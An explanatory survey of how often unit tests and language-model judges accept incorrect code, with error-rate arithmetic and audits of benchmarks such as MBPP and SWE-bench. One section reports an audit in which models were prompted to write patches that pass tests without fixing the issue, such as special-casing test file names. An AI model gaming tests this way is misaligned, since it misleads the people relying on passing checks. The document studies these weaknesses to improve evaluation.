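# False positives of model-based verifiers for code, compared with unit tests

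## Unit tests, model judges and the meaning of a false positive

A verifier is a procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate program, such as one written by a language model. An execution-based check is a verifier that runs the program, usually against unit tests, and compares its output with the expected output. A model-based verifier is a language model that takes the program as text and returns a verdict, usually without running anything. Either kind can produce a false positive, which means it accepts a program that is wrong. The harm this does depends on how developers use the verdict. They may use it to pick one program out of many candidates, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes a model produce more of whatever the verifier accepts.

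### What a passing test suite establishes

A unit test runs one part of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the output the test's author specified in advance. For example, one line of Python can assert that the median of the list 3, 1, 2 equals 2. Several tests for one task make up a test suite. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark of short exercises, provides an English description and three unit tests for each problem. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 of these problems and evaluated them on another 90.

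The usual rule is that a program has to pass every test. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the rule as a formula. For a program C and a suite of m pairs, each with an input I_j and an expected output O_j:

reward(C) = 1 if Exec(C, I_j) = O_j for every j from 1 to m, and 0 otherwise

Exec(C, I_j) is the output of running C on I_j. According to the paper, the reward is reliable only if the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy.

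Tests can rarely cover every possible input. In his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer*, Edsger Dijkstra granted that testing is a very effective way to show the presence of bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence"; he wanted programmers to develop a proof of correctness alongside the program. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If a function has only finitely many inputs, running all of them proves it correct, and for any other function the tests still prove something about the inputs they contain. Even with finitely many inputs, exhaustive testing is often impractical. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion runs per second would take well over 500 years.

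A unit test can also reject a correct program. Its author may have written the wrong expected output, or the comparison may be too strict, as when a test compares printed text character by character and rejects a program that prints 2.0 where the expected output is 2. So a failed test is strong evidence of a bug only if the test itself is sound.

### Why a model does the checking

Many tasks have no test suite. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* deals with a model that keeps training on the same problems it has to solve. Those problems come without tests or correct outputs, so the formula above cannot be applied.

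In other cases, tests exist but take a lot of resources to run. A test for a software engineering (SWE) task on a real project needs that project installed, with its dependencies, in an isolated sandbox. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gives this per-task setup as a reason execution is hard to scale. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a model to score code and reports that it performs comparably to unit-test methods when choosing among candidates, at a tenth of the latency.

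In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) study agents that fix reported issues in real code repositories. They say the tests taken from such repositories are often overly specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. They also find pass or fail too coarse a signal, because every failure gets the same score, however close the agent came to fixing the issue.

A model is still not the better checker when good tests are available. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, calls execution the most faithful reward for code generation and recommends building on it whenever compiler or test feedback is available. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) regards a model's unaided judgement of code as unreliable and looks for easily obtained signals of when to trust it. These signals would be used to decide where more demanding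 checks are needed, not to replace them.

### Forms of model-based verifier

The simplest model-based verifier is a judge, a model prompted for a verdict without special training for the job. Campos and colleagues give a model the problem and one candidate solution, ask whether the implementation is correct, and require a single-token answer, Yes or No. They take the more probable answer as the verdict. Such a judge is reference-free, meaning that its prompt includes no correct solution and no tests. The researchers ran tests only to check whether the verdicts were right. The two models in the study, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, judged code that they had generated themselves.

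Some judges choose between two candidates or rank a list instead, and the review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) catalogues code judges of all these formats. A judge that picks the better of two programs cannot produce a false positive in the strict sense, because it does not accept either program as correct. It can still prefer the worse program, and both may be wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that verdicts also change with the model, the task format and the prompt design. A model's error rate may therefore differ from one prompt to another.

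The judge that Plesner and colleagues built gets more information. It receives the generated code and a unit test written as an assert statement, and must predict whether the assertion would pass. Its answers for the individual tests add up to a reward. The judge was useful to them as a checker with errors of its own, which they could measure by running the same tests, though it saved them nothing because they could have run those tests instead.

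*SWE-World* (2026) uses the same idea for a more practical purpose, which is to let coding agents practise without Docker, the software that normally supplies an isolated environment for each project. It trains language models on records of real sessions to predict what a command would have printed. After an agent submits its final patch (the set of edits it proposes), another model acts as a "virtual test runner" and produces a test report and a pass-or-fail reward without running any tests. Even a perfect predictor would judge patches no better than the tests themselves do.

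A reward model, unlike a judge, goes through training for its task: developers fit it to programs with known outcomes until it outputs a score for correctness. Shum and colleagues train theirs to answer with one special token, YES or NO, and turn the log-probabilities of the two tokens into a score between 0 and 1:

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn the verifier's score into a verdict of correct or incorrect. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct programs but also more incorrect ones. The training labels came from running tests, so any incorrect program that passed those tests was labeled correct.

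The same reward model also takes as input the agent's whole trajectory, the full record of steps that led to the final edit. The trajectory may hold useful evidence, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug, but it also contains the agent's own reasoning about why the fix is right. Raghavendra and colleagues withhold the trajectory from every verifier they compare, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can unduly influence the verdict. In their own method, an agent explores the repository and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the issue. A judge then marks each item 0 or 1 based on the final patch alone, and the score is a weighted average of the marks, with weights from 1 to 3.

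Tests written by a model share features of both unit tests and model judges. In a method that Raghavendra and colleagues call Agentic Tests, an agent inspects the repository and writes a test file for the issue, and every candidate then runs against that file. Because the code is executed, a candidate can't pass just by looking plausible. But a model chooses the inputs and expected outputs, so if it misreads the task, its tests reject correct programs and accept ones that share the mistake.

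### A median function that both kinds of check may accept

This example is an illustration and does not come from any experiment. The task reads: return the median of a non-empty list of numbers, and for a list of even length return the mean of the two middle values. A model writes:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the function returns 3. The right answer is 2.5.

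Suppose the test suite contains the lists [5], [3, 1, 2] and [9, 1, 7, 3, 5]. The function returns the expected outputs, 5, 2 and 5. All three lists have odd length, and the function is correct for odd lengths, so adding more such lists would not expose the error. A list of even length might not expose it either. In [1, 2, 2, 3], both middle values are 2, so the function correctly returns 2.

A judge that reads the code may also accept it, but for a different reason. The code is short and tidy, and it computes the median in the familiar way, by sorting the list and taking the middle element. The judge's prompt contains the whole function and the sentence about even lengths, so the judge could find the fault by working through one list of four numbers, but it may not do so. The suite's author can fix the suite by adding the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with the answer 2.5, after which the suite rejects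 this function every time, but there is no equally simple fix for the judge.

The intermediate forms can fail here too. A judge that predicts test outcomes could predict all three correctly and would then accept the faulty function. A model that writes the tests might give 3 as the expected output for 1, 2, 3, 4, so the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

### Counting the errors

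A program is correct or incorrect, and a verifier accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for 1,000 hypothetical programs, of which 100 are correct.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program (100) | true positive: 90 | false negative: 10 |
| Incorrect program (900) | false positive: 180 | true negative: 720 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect programs that the verifier accepts, here 180 out of 900, or 20%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct programs that it rejects, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, equivalently defines the FPR as the probability of a reward given that the response is wrong, and the FNR as the probability of no reward given that it is right.

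Precision answers a different question: of the programs that the verifier accepted, how many are correct? In the table it is 90 out of 270, or 33%. Two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, although the verifier catches four wrong programs out of five. Precision depends on both error rates and on the share c of candidates that are correct:

precision = c × (1 − FNR) / (c × (1 − FNR) + (1 − c) × FPR)

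With the error rates unchanged, precision rises to 82% if half the candidates are correct and to 98% if nine in ten are. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of candidates that are correct. Plesner and colleagues caution that the precision they measure for a judge can change during training merely because the model being trained has become better or worse at the task. Accuracy can also mislead. The verifier in the table is right 81% of the time, but one that rejected every program would be right 90% of the time.

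All these counts require knowing which programs are correct. Most studies use the result of a test suite as the reference label, the verdict that researchers treat as the truth. Campos and colleagues follow the common practice of calling a candidate correct if it passes all tests. Plesner and colleagues call their executed tests an "error-free" verifier, but add that a finite suite does not establish correctness on every input. If the three odd-length tests supply the reference label for the median function, a judge that accepts the function scores a true positive, and a judge that rejects it because it mishandles even-length inputs scores a false negative.

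### Verdicts as training rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of an automatic check. The model in training, called the policy, receives a task and samples an answer, called a rollout. For code, the check typically runs the program against its tests and returns a reward, in the simplest case 1 or 0. The training update then makes high-reward answers more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and credit the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. They write that part of its appeal was a widespread assumption that such rewards are difficult to game. The same procedure works with any source of reward, including a judge's verdict or a reward model's score.

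Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn those rewards into an update. The policy answers each task several times, 16 times in the training runs of Plesner and colleagues. For each answer, or rollout, GRPO calculates an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, instead needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two rollouts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two get an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to that update. The calculation uses only the rewards, so a rollout with the faulty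 median function receives the same advantage as a correct one in its group whenever the verifier gives both the same reward.

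## How far a passing test suite can serve as the reference

When test results serve as the reference label, errors in the tests affect the verifier's measured error rate. Audits of widely used benchmarks have found tests that accept wrong programs or reject correct ones, sometimes on a large share of the tasks.

### Wrong programs that pass a small suite

In 2023, a project called EvalPlus enlarged the test suites of existing benchmarks, including HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered models' pass@k scores, which measure the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. The largest drops were between 19.3% and 28.9%. Scores fell because some programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. In addition, 11% of the reference solutions supplied with the problems were wrong.

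EvalPlus also extended MBPP, the benchmark of short exercises that Plesner and colleagues used for training. MBPP has 3.1 tests per task on average, and the extension, MBPP+, adds 105.4. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used the original and extra tests to find where the original ones let wrong programs through. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small code model, and ran each program against both sets. Pooled over the tasks, 15.30% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, or 13.71% after Zhang removed cases caused by known faults in the tests.

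Under Zhang's definition of leakiness, the 15.30% figure is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extended tests. This equals one minus precision if the extended tests are right. Gupta and Joshi instead describe it as the share of samples rejected by the extended tests that the original tests accept, which would make it a false-positive rate. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 programs pass the original tests and that 15.3% of those, about 77, are wrong. If the 500 rejected programs are also wrong, the original tests have accepted 77 of 577 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of 13%. If 900 programs pass instead, the same 15.3% corresponds to a false-positive rate of 58%.

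Zhang also reports this share for two much stronger models, this time explicitly among passing programs. It was 15.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which passed the original tests 95% of the time, and 13.6% for MiMo-v2.5-Pro. If wrong programs were the only source of disagreement between the two sets of tests, stronger models should produce less of it. The nearly constant share suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the extra tests themselves.

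Leaks are spread very unevenly across tasks. At least one passing program failed the extra tests on 124 of the 378 MBPP tasks, about a third. This is an undercount, because 16 samples per task are too few to expose every gap in the tests. When Zhang looked at the many more programs that the model produced during training, leaks appeared on 74 further tasks, though the overall share hardly changed. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 training tasks. Programs from three unrelated small models also tended to leak on the same tasks, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.75, so the leaks depend to a good extent on the test suite rather than on the particular model.

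Problems from programming competitions also have thin test suites. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues counted about 4,000 problems with five or fewer tests in a collection that researchers use for training. They also describe "slow positives", programs that give right answers but take too long. Weak tests accept these programs because the test inputs are too small to reveal the delay. Whether such a program is wrong depends on the task, since competition problems normally set a time limit and short exercises usually have no speed requirement.

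### Wrong patches that pass a project's tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. A model writes a patch to resolve each issue, and tests from the project check the patch. The benchmark also includes the developers' own fix for each issue, known as the gold patch.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that pass the tests without solving the issue. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one patch passed but behaved differently from the gold patch on some input. For example, one patch for the web framework Django set the required variables only for the exact file names in the test. On R2E-Gym, a set of repository tasks for training coding agents, such a patch passed on 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks.

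Zhang quotes higher figures from the audit's first version (25% to 28.5% of tasks), as do Gupta and Joshi. Rajan has since corrected these figures. The first version counted 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on three of them every passing patch matched the gold fix apart from trivial differences in wording, so the attacking model had solved the issue it was supposed to leave unsolved.

The corrected rate still depends heavily on the attacker. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models had the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which a model in training would not have. Without them, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks. The rate also depends on the definition of a wrong patch. It is 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 when only differences on inputs stated in the issue count. These rates are the share of tasks on which a deliberate attempt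 to fool the tests succeeds. They are not false-positive rates, and they give little indication of how often an ordinary wrong patch passes.

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 ordinary past changes from eight C projects. They ran the projects' own test suites where possible and had two doctoral students inspect the results by hand. On the video library FFmpeg, all 56 GPT-4o patches that were tested passed. The inspectors judged only 10 of the model's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches (82%) were wrong.

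Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, so the suite can check that a patch doesn't break existing behavior, but not that it fixes the bug. In eight of the FFmpeg cases, GPT-4o returned the code unchanged, which passes a suite that has no test for the bug. SWE-bench avoids this gap because its tasks include tests that fail until a patch resolves the issue. The FFmpeg result is therefore a reason for caution about using a project's existing suite as the reference, but it doesn't justify applying the 82% to benchmarks. GPT-4o is also a model from 2024, and a stronger one would presumably have submitted fewer wrong patches.

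### Correct programs that fail the tests

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that examined 138 hard tasks. According to Rajan's summary, the tests rejected correct solutions on at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Even if none of the other 362 tasks had this fault, about 16% of the benchmark would.

The 59.4% does not apply to the benchmark as a whole, because bad tests are likely to be more common among the hard tasks. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a task look hard, because models keep failing it. For instance, an overly specific test of the kind Shum and colleagues criticized may check for the exact wording of an error message that does not appear in the issue.

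A later OpenAI audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type, were broken. That figure includes tasks broken in ways other than rejecting correct patches. According to Rajan, the benchmark's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to search for wrong patches that would pass the tests on 100 tasks from the repaired version and found them for 23, so even careful repair had not made the tests a safe reference.

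### Programs on which two references disagree

A program that passes a small test suite and fails a larger one is not necessarily wrong, because the extra tests may be faulty. Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward under the original MBPP tests, in runs that trained the small Qwen model, but had failed the extra tests. Zhang wrote rules for separating real bugs from faults in the tests, applied them to every program, and verified only 1,342 (47.57%) as wrong.

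Several kinds of fault explain most of the others:

- EvalPlus computes the expected outputs by running a reference solution, so a bug in that solution turns into wrong tests. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. For "Aaa" the right answer is 1, but the test expects 0. Of the 102 extra tests for this task, 48 expect an answer that a correct program does not give.
- Some inputs break the task's own rules. A task on sums of squares requires a whole number, but three of its tests supply a decimal such as 1000000.0, and programs that rely on the rule crash. All 97 disputed programs for this task failed because of the tests.
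- The reference solution may follow a convention that the task never states. One task says to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter. Its reference solution also puts a condition on the remaining letters, so a program that does what the task says fails 38 of 111 tests.
- The task may leave a case open. Are the brackets in an empty string balanced? The task doesn't say, but a test expects one particular answer, and for 60 of 81 disputed programs it was the only test they failed.
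- A correct program may simply be too slow for the large inputs in the extra tests.

The 47.57% figure depends on judgement. The share was 68.84% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang added more. These additions could only change a program's verdict from wrong to acceptable, so a stricter reader could count more of the programs as wrong. One person made all the rulings, and language models did much of the analysis. The shares for two other small models were 45.37% and 62.78%, the second after a less thorough audit.

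If every task counts equally, regardless of how many disputed programs it produced, the share of disputed programs that are truly wrong averages 80.8%. So on most tasks, the larger suite was usually right to reject a program. The overall figure is lower because a smaller number of tasks with faulty tests produced a great many disputed programs.

A gold patch, the official fix for an issue, has the same limits as a larger test suite. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train a coding agent. All of them differed in their text from the gold patch. When Rajan ran them beside it, 60.7% gave a different result on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewed this last group and judged only 60 patches to be wrong, 6.9% of the 873. Most of the others in that group differed in harmless ways, such as the order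 or format of the output. Fifteen of the harmless patches followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did.

A second model reviewed the same patches without seeing the first one's verdicts. Both models called the same 6.4% of the 873 patches wrong, and at least one of them called 10.5% wrong. No person labelled any of these patches, which is a problem for a study of judge errors because the reference labels would also come from judges. Rajan reduces this problem by having the reviewer judge only patches that have already behaved differently from the known fix when executed. The reviewer can still accept a wrong patch or call a harmless difference a bug, but it can't reject a patch that matched the known fix on every input tried.

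### Consequences for a judge's measured error rate

The 1,000 programs from the earlier calculation can show how this affects a judge. With Zhang's two shares, 77 of the 500 programs that pass the original tests fail the extended suite, and about half of those 77 are actually wrong. The example assumes the two suites are right wherever they agree. The judge's acceptance rates are invented. It accepts 90% of correct programs, 5% of the wrong programs that fail both suites, and about half of the wrong programs that pass the original tests, on the assumption that subtle bugs are harder to detect.

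| Programs | Number | Original tests | Extended tests | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 423 | pass | pass | 381 |
| Correct, but the extended tests are faulty | 40 | pass | fail | 36 |
| Wrong, with a subtle bug | 37 | pass | fail | 18 |
| Wrong, with an obvious bug | 500 | fail | fail | 25 |

The judge accepts 43 of the 537 wrong programs, so its true false-positive rate is 8.0%. A researcher who uses the original tests as the reference sees only the 500 obvious failures and reports 25 out of 500, or 5.0%. This rate is too low because the original tests miss the wrong programs that the judge is most likely to accept. A researcher who uses the extended tests reports 79 out of 577, or 13.7%. This rate is too high because some of the added tests are faulty and fail correct programs, so the researcher counts some of the judge's correct verdicts as errors.

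Even a perfect judge would have a recorded false-positive rate of 6.9%, because it would accept the 40 correct programs that fail the extended tests. A difference of a few points between two judges may therefore come from their verdicts on these programs. The more accurate judge can score worse, because matching a faulty test's result improves the score.

The distortion from faulty tests has a simple form. Let q be the share of test-rejected programs that are in fact correct, a the rate at which the judge accepts those, and f the rate at which it accepts the truly wrong ones among the rejected. Then:

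measured FPR = (1 − q) × f + q × a

A decent judge accepts correct programs far more often than wrong ones, so a is larger than f and the measured rate is too high. The size of the error depends mostly on q. Zhang's adjudication does not give q directly, because it covers only programs on which the two sets of tests disagree. Most wrong programs in the example fail both suites, so q is 7% among all rejected programs, compared with about one half among the disputed ones. q would be higher on a benchmark with few obvious failures, such as one where a strong model writes nearly all the candidates, because far fewer programs would fail the original tests but the faulty tests would still reject correct ones.

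The formula covers only the programs that the tests reject. If a program passes and a judge rejects it for a bug that the tests missed, the rejection counts as a false negative, as with the median function. Such bugs may therefore account for part of the rejection rate of judges that are said to err mostly by rejecting correct code.

### Building a better reference label

Steps already tried in the audits can produce a better label, although each takes more work than running a benchmark's own tests.

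The first step is to add tests while keeping the originals, because the extra tests do not necessarily include them. On 313 of the 378 MBPP tasks, the original and extra tests have no input in common. In Zhang's training runs that used the extra tests as the reward, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed an original test. A program should therefore have to pass both sets. New inputs also need to obey the task's rules. Ye and colleagues have a model turn the task description into a small validation program, which discards any input that is out of range or in the wrong format. They then run the new suites on deliberately faulty solutions. When the strongest model wrote the test generators, the suites detected 93% of these solutions, more than the original tests did. But a model also wrote the faulty solutions, and real mistakes may be harder to detect.

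If one reference solution generates all the expected outputs, a bug in it will make the output wrong in every test it affects, as in the task on capital letters. Running a second, independently written solution on the same inputs exposes many such bugs, and a person can settle the cases where the two disagree. Both solutions may still misread the task in the same way, so agreement doesn't prove that an output is correct. It also helps to run the reference twice and drop any input on which its result changes, as Rajan does, since a program should not fail because of random numbers or timing. The suite should not test cases that the task leaves open.

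After that, people should read a random sample of the programs that includes all four combinations of test result and judge verdict. Programs that the tests reject and the judge accepts deserve the most attention, because the measured false-positive rate depends directly on them. Programs that both accept are also necessary, because no other step can reveal a bug that the tests and the judge both missed. If the sample over-represents some combinations, the researcher has to weight the results accordingly. Readers should not know the judge's verdict, and they need an "unclear" option for ambiguous tasks.

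Reading code once and voting on it isn't enough to label it reliably. In Zhang's first attempt at a hand audit, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on properties of the tests. In the second, 6 of 20 programs already labelled as wrong had to be reclassified after someone looked at the evidence. Labels are easier to check when each task has written rules and each program labelled as wrong comes with an input on which it fails. Chong and colleagues had two people assess every patch independently and report complete agreement between them. If models read the code instead, they should at least come from a different model family than the judge under study, and a person should check some of their verdicts.

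Finally, the researcher should report how uncertain the label is. The sample gives an estimate of q. Even with no knowledge of how the judge treats correct programs that fail the tests, the true rate f among test-rejected programs must lie within these limits, where m is the measured rate:

(m − q) / (1 − q) ≤ f ≤ m / (1 − q)

In the example, m is 13.7% and q is 6.9%, so f lies between 7.3% and 14.7%. If the sample leaves q uncertain, the limits must cover its plausible range. The confidence interval must also account for errors clustering by task, because one faulty test can mislabel a hundred programs. Zhang's 95% interval around 47.57%, calculated by resampling whole tasks, ran from 36.4% to 60.5%. Treating the 2,821 programs as independent would have narrowed it to about 46% to 49%.

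## Measuring how often a judge accepts incorrect programs

Once every program has a reference label, a judge's false-positive rate is simple to calculate, but it depends on which programs and prompt the judge is given and how the researcher treats answers without a clear verdict. These choices account for a good part of the variation in the studies below, where false-positive rates range from 0% to 92%.

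### Choosing and labelling the programs

The pool should resemble the programs the judge will evaluate in use. If the judge will screen one model's answers, the researcher should sample answers from that model, on similar tasks and with the same sampling settings. Planting bugs in correct programs is easier and gives a matched correct and incorrect program for every task, but a planted bug may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own mistakes. During reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the researcher has to sample new programs throughout training.

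Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, collected natural mistakes using LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new programming problems. Zhou took the 120 most recent problems that ask for a function, since recent problems are less likely to be in models' training data. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, wrote the solutions, and Zhou repeated the sampling three times. Each run produced about 100 programs with valid syntax, and about 70 of them failed the unit tests.

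The pool also needs enough wrong programs to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If the rate is near 50%, estimating it to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 wrong programs, each from a different task. A weak model produces that many quickly. A model that solves 95% of its tasks would need almost 8,000 tasks to produce them, or harder tasks that no longer match the intended use.

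Before using tests as labels, it's worth checking that they reject programs that do nothing. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) started with the 460 Java and Python tasks in the CoderEval benchmark. They dropped 59 because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests, and another 27 because an empty function, or one that only returned a fixed value, passed. Such checks find only the most obvious faults, not the subtler label errors described earlier.

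### Fixing the prompt and the threshold

Zhou gave the judges the problem and the code but not the tests, and an automated check confirmed that no prompt contained them. One judge, Llama-3.1-8B, depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It accepted 10% of the correct programs and none of the incorrect ones with a strict prompt, but 97% and 92% respectively with a balanced prompt. Its verdicts carried little information under either prompt, and Zhou concludes that no setting makes this model useful as a reference-free judge of code.

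Crupi and colleagues found much less sensitivity to the prompt. When they gave eight judges four prompts, some of which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judges' agreement with the tests changed little. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But a stable kappa doesn't show that the false-positive rate is stable, because kappa can stay low while a judge goes from rejecting nearly every program to accepting nearly every program. If 30% of the programs are correct, for example, the two Llama results above give kappas of about 0.13 and 0.03.

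The researcher should finalize the prompt using a separate set of tasks, then publish its full text, not just a short description. Zhou's appendix, for example, describes the main audit's prompt as "balanced" in one passage and "strict" in another, and Llama's false-positive rate differed by 92 percentage points between the balanced and strict prompts.

A judge that answers yes or no has no threshold to set, but a verifier that returns a score does. The researcher should choose that threshold on the separate tasks too, or report both error rates over a range of thresholds. Choosing the threshold that looks best on the final results makes the verifier seem better than it will be on new programs.

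Some answers contain no verdict because the judge ran out of tokens or ignored the format. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict on 22% of the Python functions, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-4-turbo. Counting a missing verdict as a rejection lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, while leaving it out may remove the programs that are hardest to judge. In a second pool from the same LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-1.7B's acceptance rate exceeded the tests' pass rate by 20 points over all candidates, but by 27.5 points when Zhou counted only readable verdicts. A paper should report how many verdicts were missing and how it handled them.

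### Two error rates instead of one accuracy figure

In Zhou's main audit, Qwen3-1.7B judged the programs it had written itself. It accepted 44.5% of the incorrect ones. The tests passed 30.1% of all the programs, and the judge's acceptance rate was 27.5 points higher than that. This difference, which Zhou calls the judge-truth gap, depends on both error rates and on the share c of programs that are correct:

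gap = (1 − c) × FPR − c × FNR

Accepting wrong programs widens the gap and rejecting correct ones narrows it. With Zhou's figures:

0.275 = 0.699 × 0.445 − 0.301 × FNR

The judge's false-negative rate is about 0.12, so it accepts about 88% of the correct programs. It accepts 57.6% of all programs (30.1% plus 27.5%). Correct programs make up 26.5 of those 57.6 percentage points, so the precision is about 46%. An accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right, although acceptance raises the chance that it is correct from 30% to 46%.

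The table gives the same calculation for the other judges. The false-positive rates are Zhou's, and the values in the last two columns hold if 30.1% of the programs are correct.

| Judge | Incorrect programs accepted (FPR) | Correct programs rejected (FNR) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, judging its own programs | 44.5% | 12% | 46% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.0% | 13% | 38% | 54% |
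| Qwen3-8B | 25.7% | 5% | 61% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict prompt | 0% | 90% | 100% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced prompt | 92% | 3% | 31% | 35% |

The strict Llama judge has higher accuracy than Qwen3-1.7B, even though it accepts only 3% of programs and rejects nine tenths of the correct ones. A judge can raise its accuracy by rejecting more programs when most are incorrect, or by accepting more when most are correct. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge's errors come from accepting incorrect programs or rejecting correct ones.

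Larger judges did not always do better. Gemma-3-12B, which has about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, accepted more of the incorrect programs. Qwen3-8B was clearly the best of the group, but about four in ten of the programs it accepted were incorrect.

The gap can't replace the two rates either. Crupi and colleagues call it the "bias coefficient" and define it as the average of the judge's verdicts, counted as 0 or 1, minus the average of the test results. It is positive when the judge accepts too many programs and negative when it accepts too few. In their example, a judge that gets all ten programs wrong, rejecting five correct ones and accepting five incorrect ones, has a coefficient of zero.

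### Splitting the rates by author and difficulty

Crupi and colleagues had eight models write solutions to the CoderEval tasks and then judge each other's code, their own code and the benchmark's human-written solutions. That came to 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo agreed best with the tests, but not closely:

| Judge and language | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
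|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 72% | 50% |
| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 46% | 35% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, Java | 82% | 79% |

On Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected more than half of the correct functions and accepted a third of the incorrect ones. The small DeepSeek model accepted correct and incorrect methods at nearly the same rate, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

The bias coefficient varied with the code's author. For Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was +0.19 to +0.35 for the other models' code, +0.41 for its own, and −0.47 for human-written code. The researchers found the preference for its own code statistically significant but negligible in size.

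That last comparison is less fair than it looks, because the researchers had removed every task whose human-written solution failed the tests. This left no incorrect human-written programs for a judge to accept, so the coefficient for that group could only be zero or negative. The value of −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of these correct methods. The difference still seems to be real, because GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all correct Java methods, human-written and model-written together, so it must have rejected fewer than 28% of the correct model-written ones. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code looks less natural to a language model.

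A single false-positive rate for the whole pool can also hide a high rate for one author. Rearranging the formula for the gap gives FPR = (gap + c × FNR) / (1 − c). GPT-4-turbo's gap on its own Java code was 0.41, so its false-positive rate on that code was at least 41%. If 30% of the code was correct, the rate was at least 59%, compared with 50% over all authors.

A judge's overall false-positive rate also depends on how hard the errors in the incorrect programs are to detect. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of programs with gross errors and 60% of programs with subtle ones. The same judge would have an overall false-positive rate of 20% if four fifths of the incorrect programs had gross errors, and 50% if four fifths had subtle ones.

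Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, measured the effect of difficulty separately from the effect of the strength of the model that wrote the programs. They used reinforcement learning to train verifiers of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to find the one fully correct program in a list of two to five solutions to a contest problem. The wrong programs passed at most half of the tests in the easy lists and 70% to 90% in the hard lists. The best 14-billion-parameter verifier picked the right program in 88.0% of the easy lists and 66.8% of the hard ones. When stronger models had written the programs in the easy lists, the figure was 83.7%. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

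Near misses therefore increased false positives more than stronger models did. But the researchers kept the incorrect programs equally far from correct when they switched to stronger models. In practice, a stronger model's failures may also be closer to correct, and then both effects would increase false positives.

These verifiers only choose among candidates, so their false-positive rates can't be calculated from their success rates. *CodeJudgeBench*, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, has the same limit because it tested 26 judges on code generation, code repair and unit-test generation by having them choose between two candidates.

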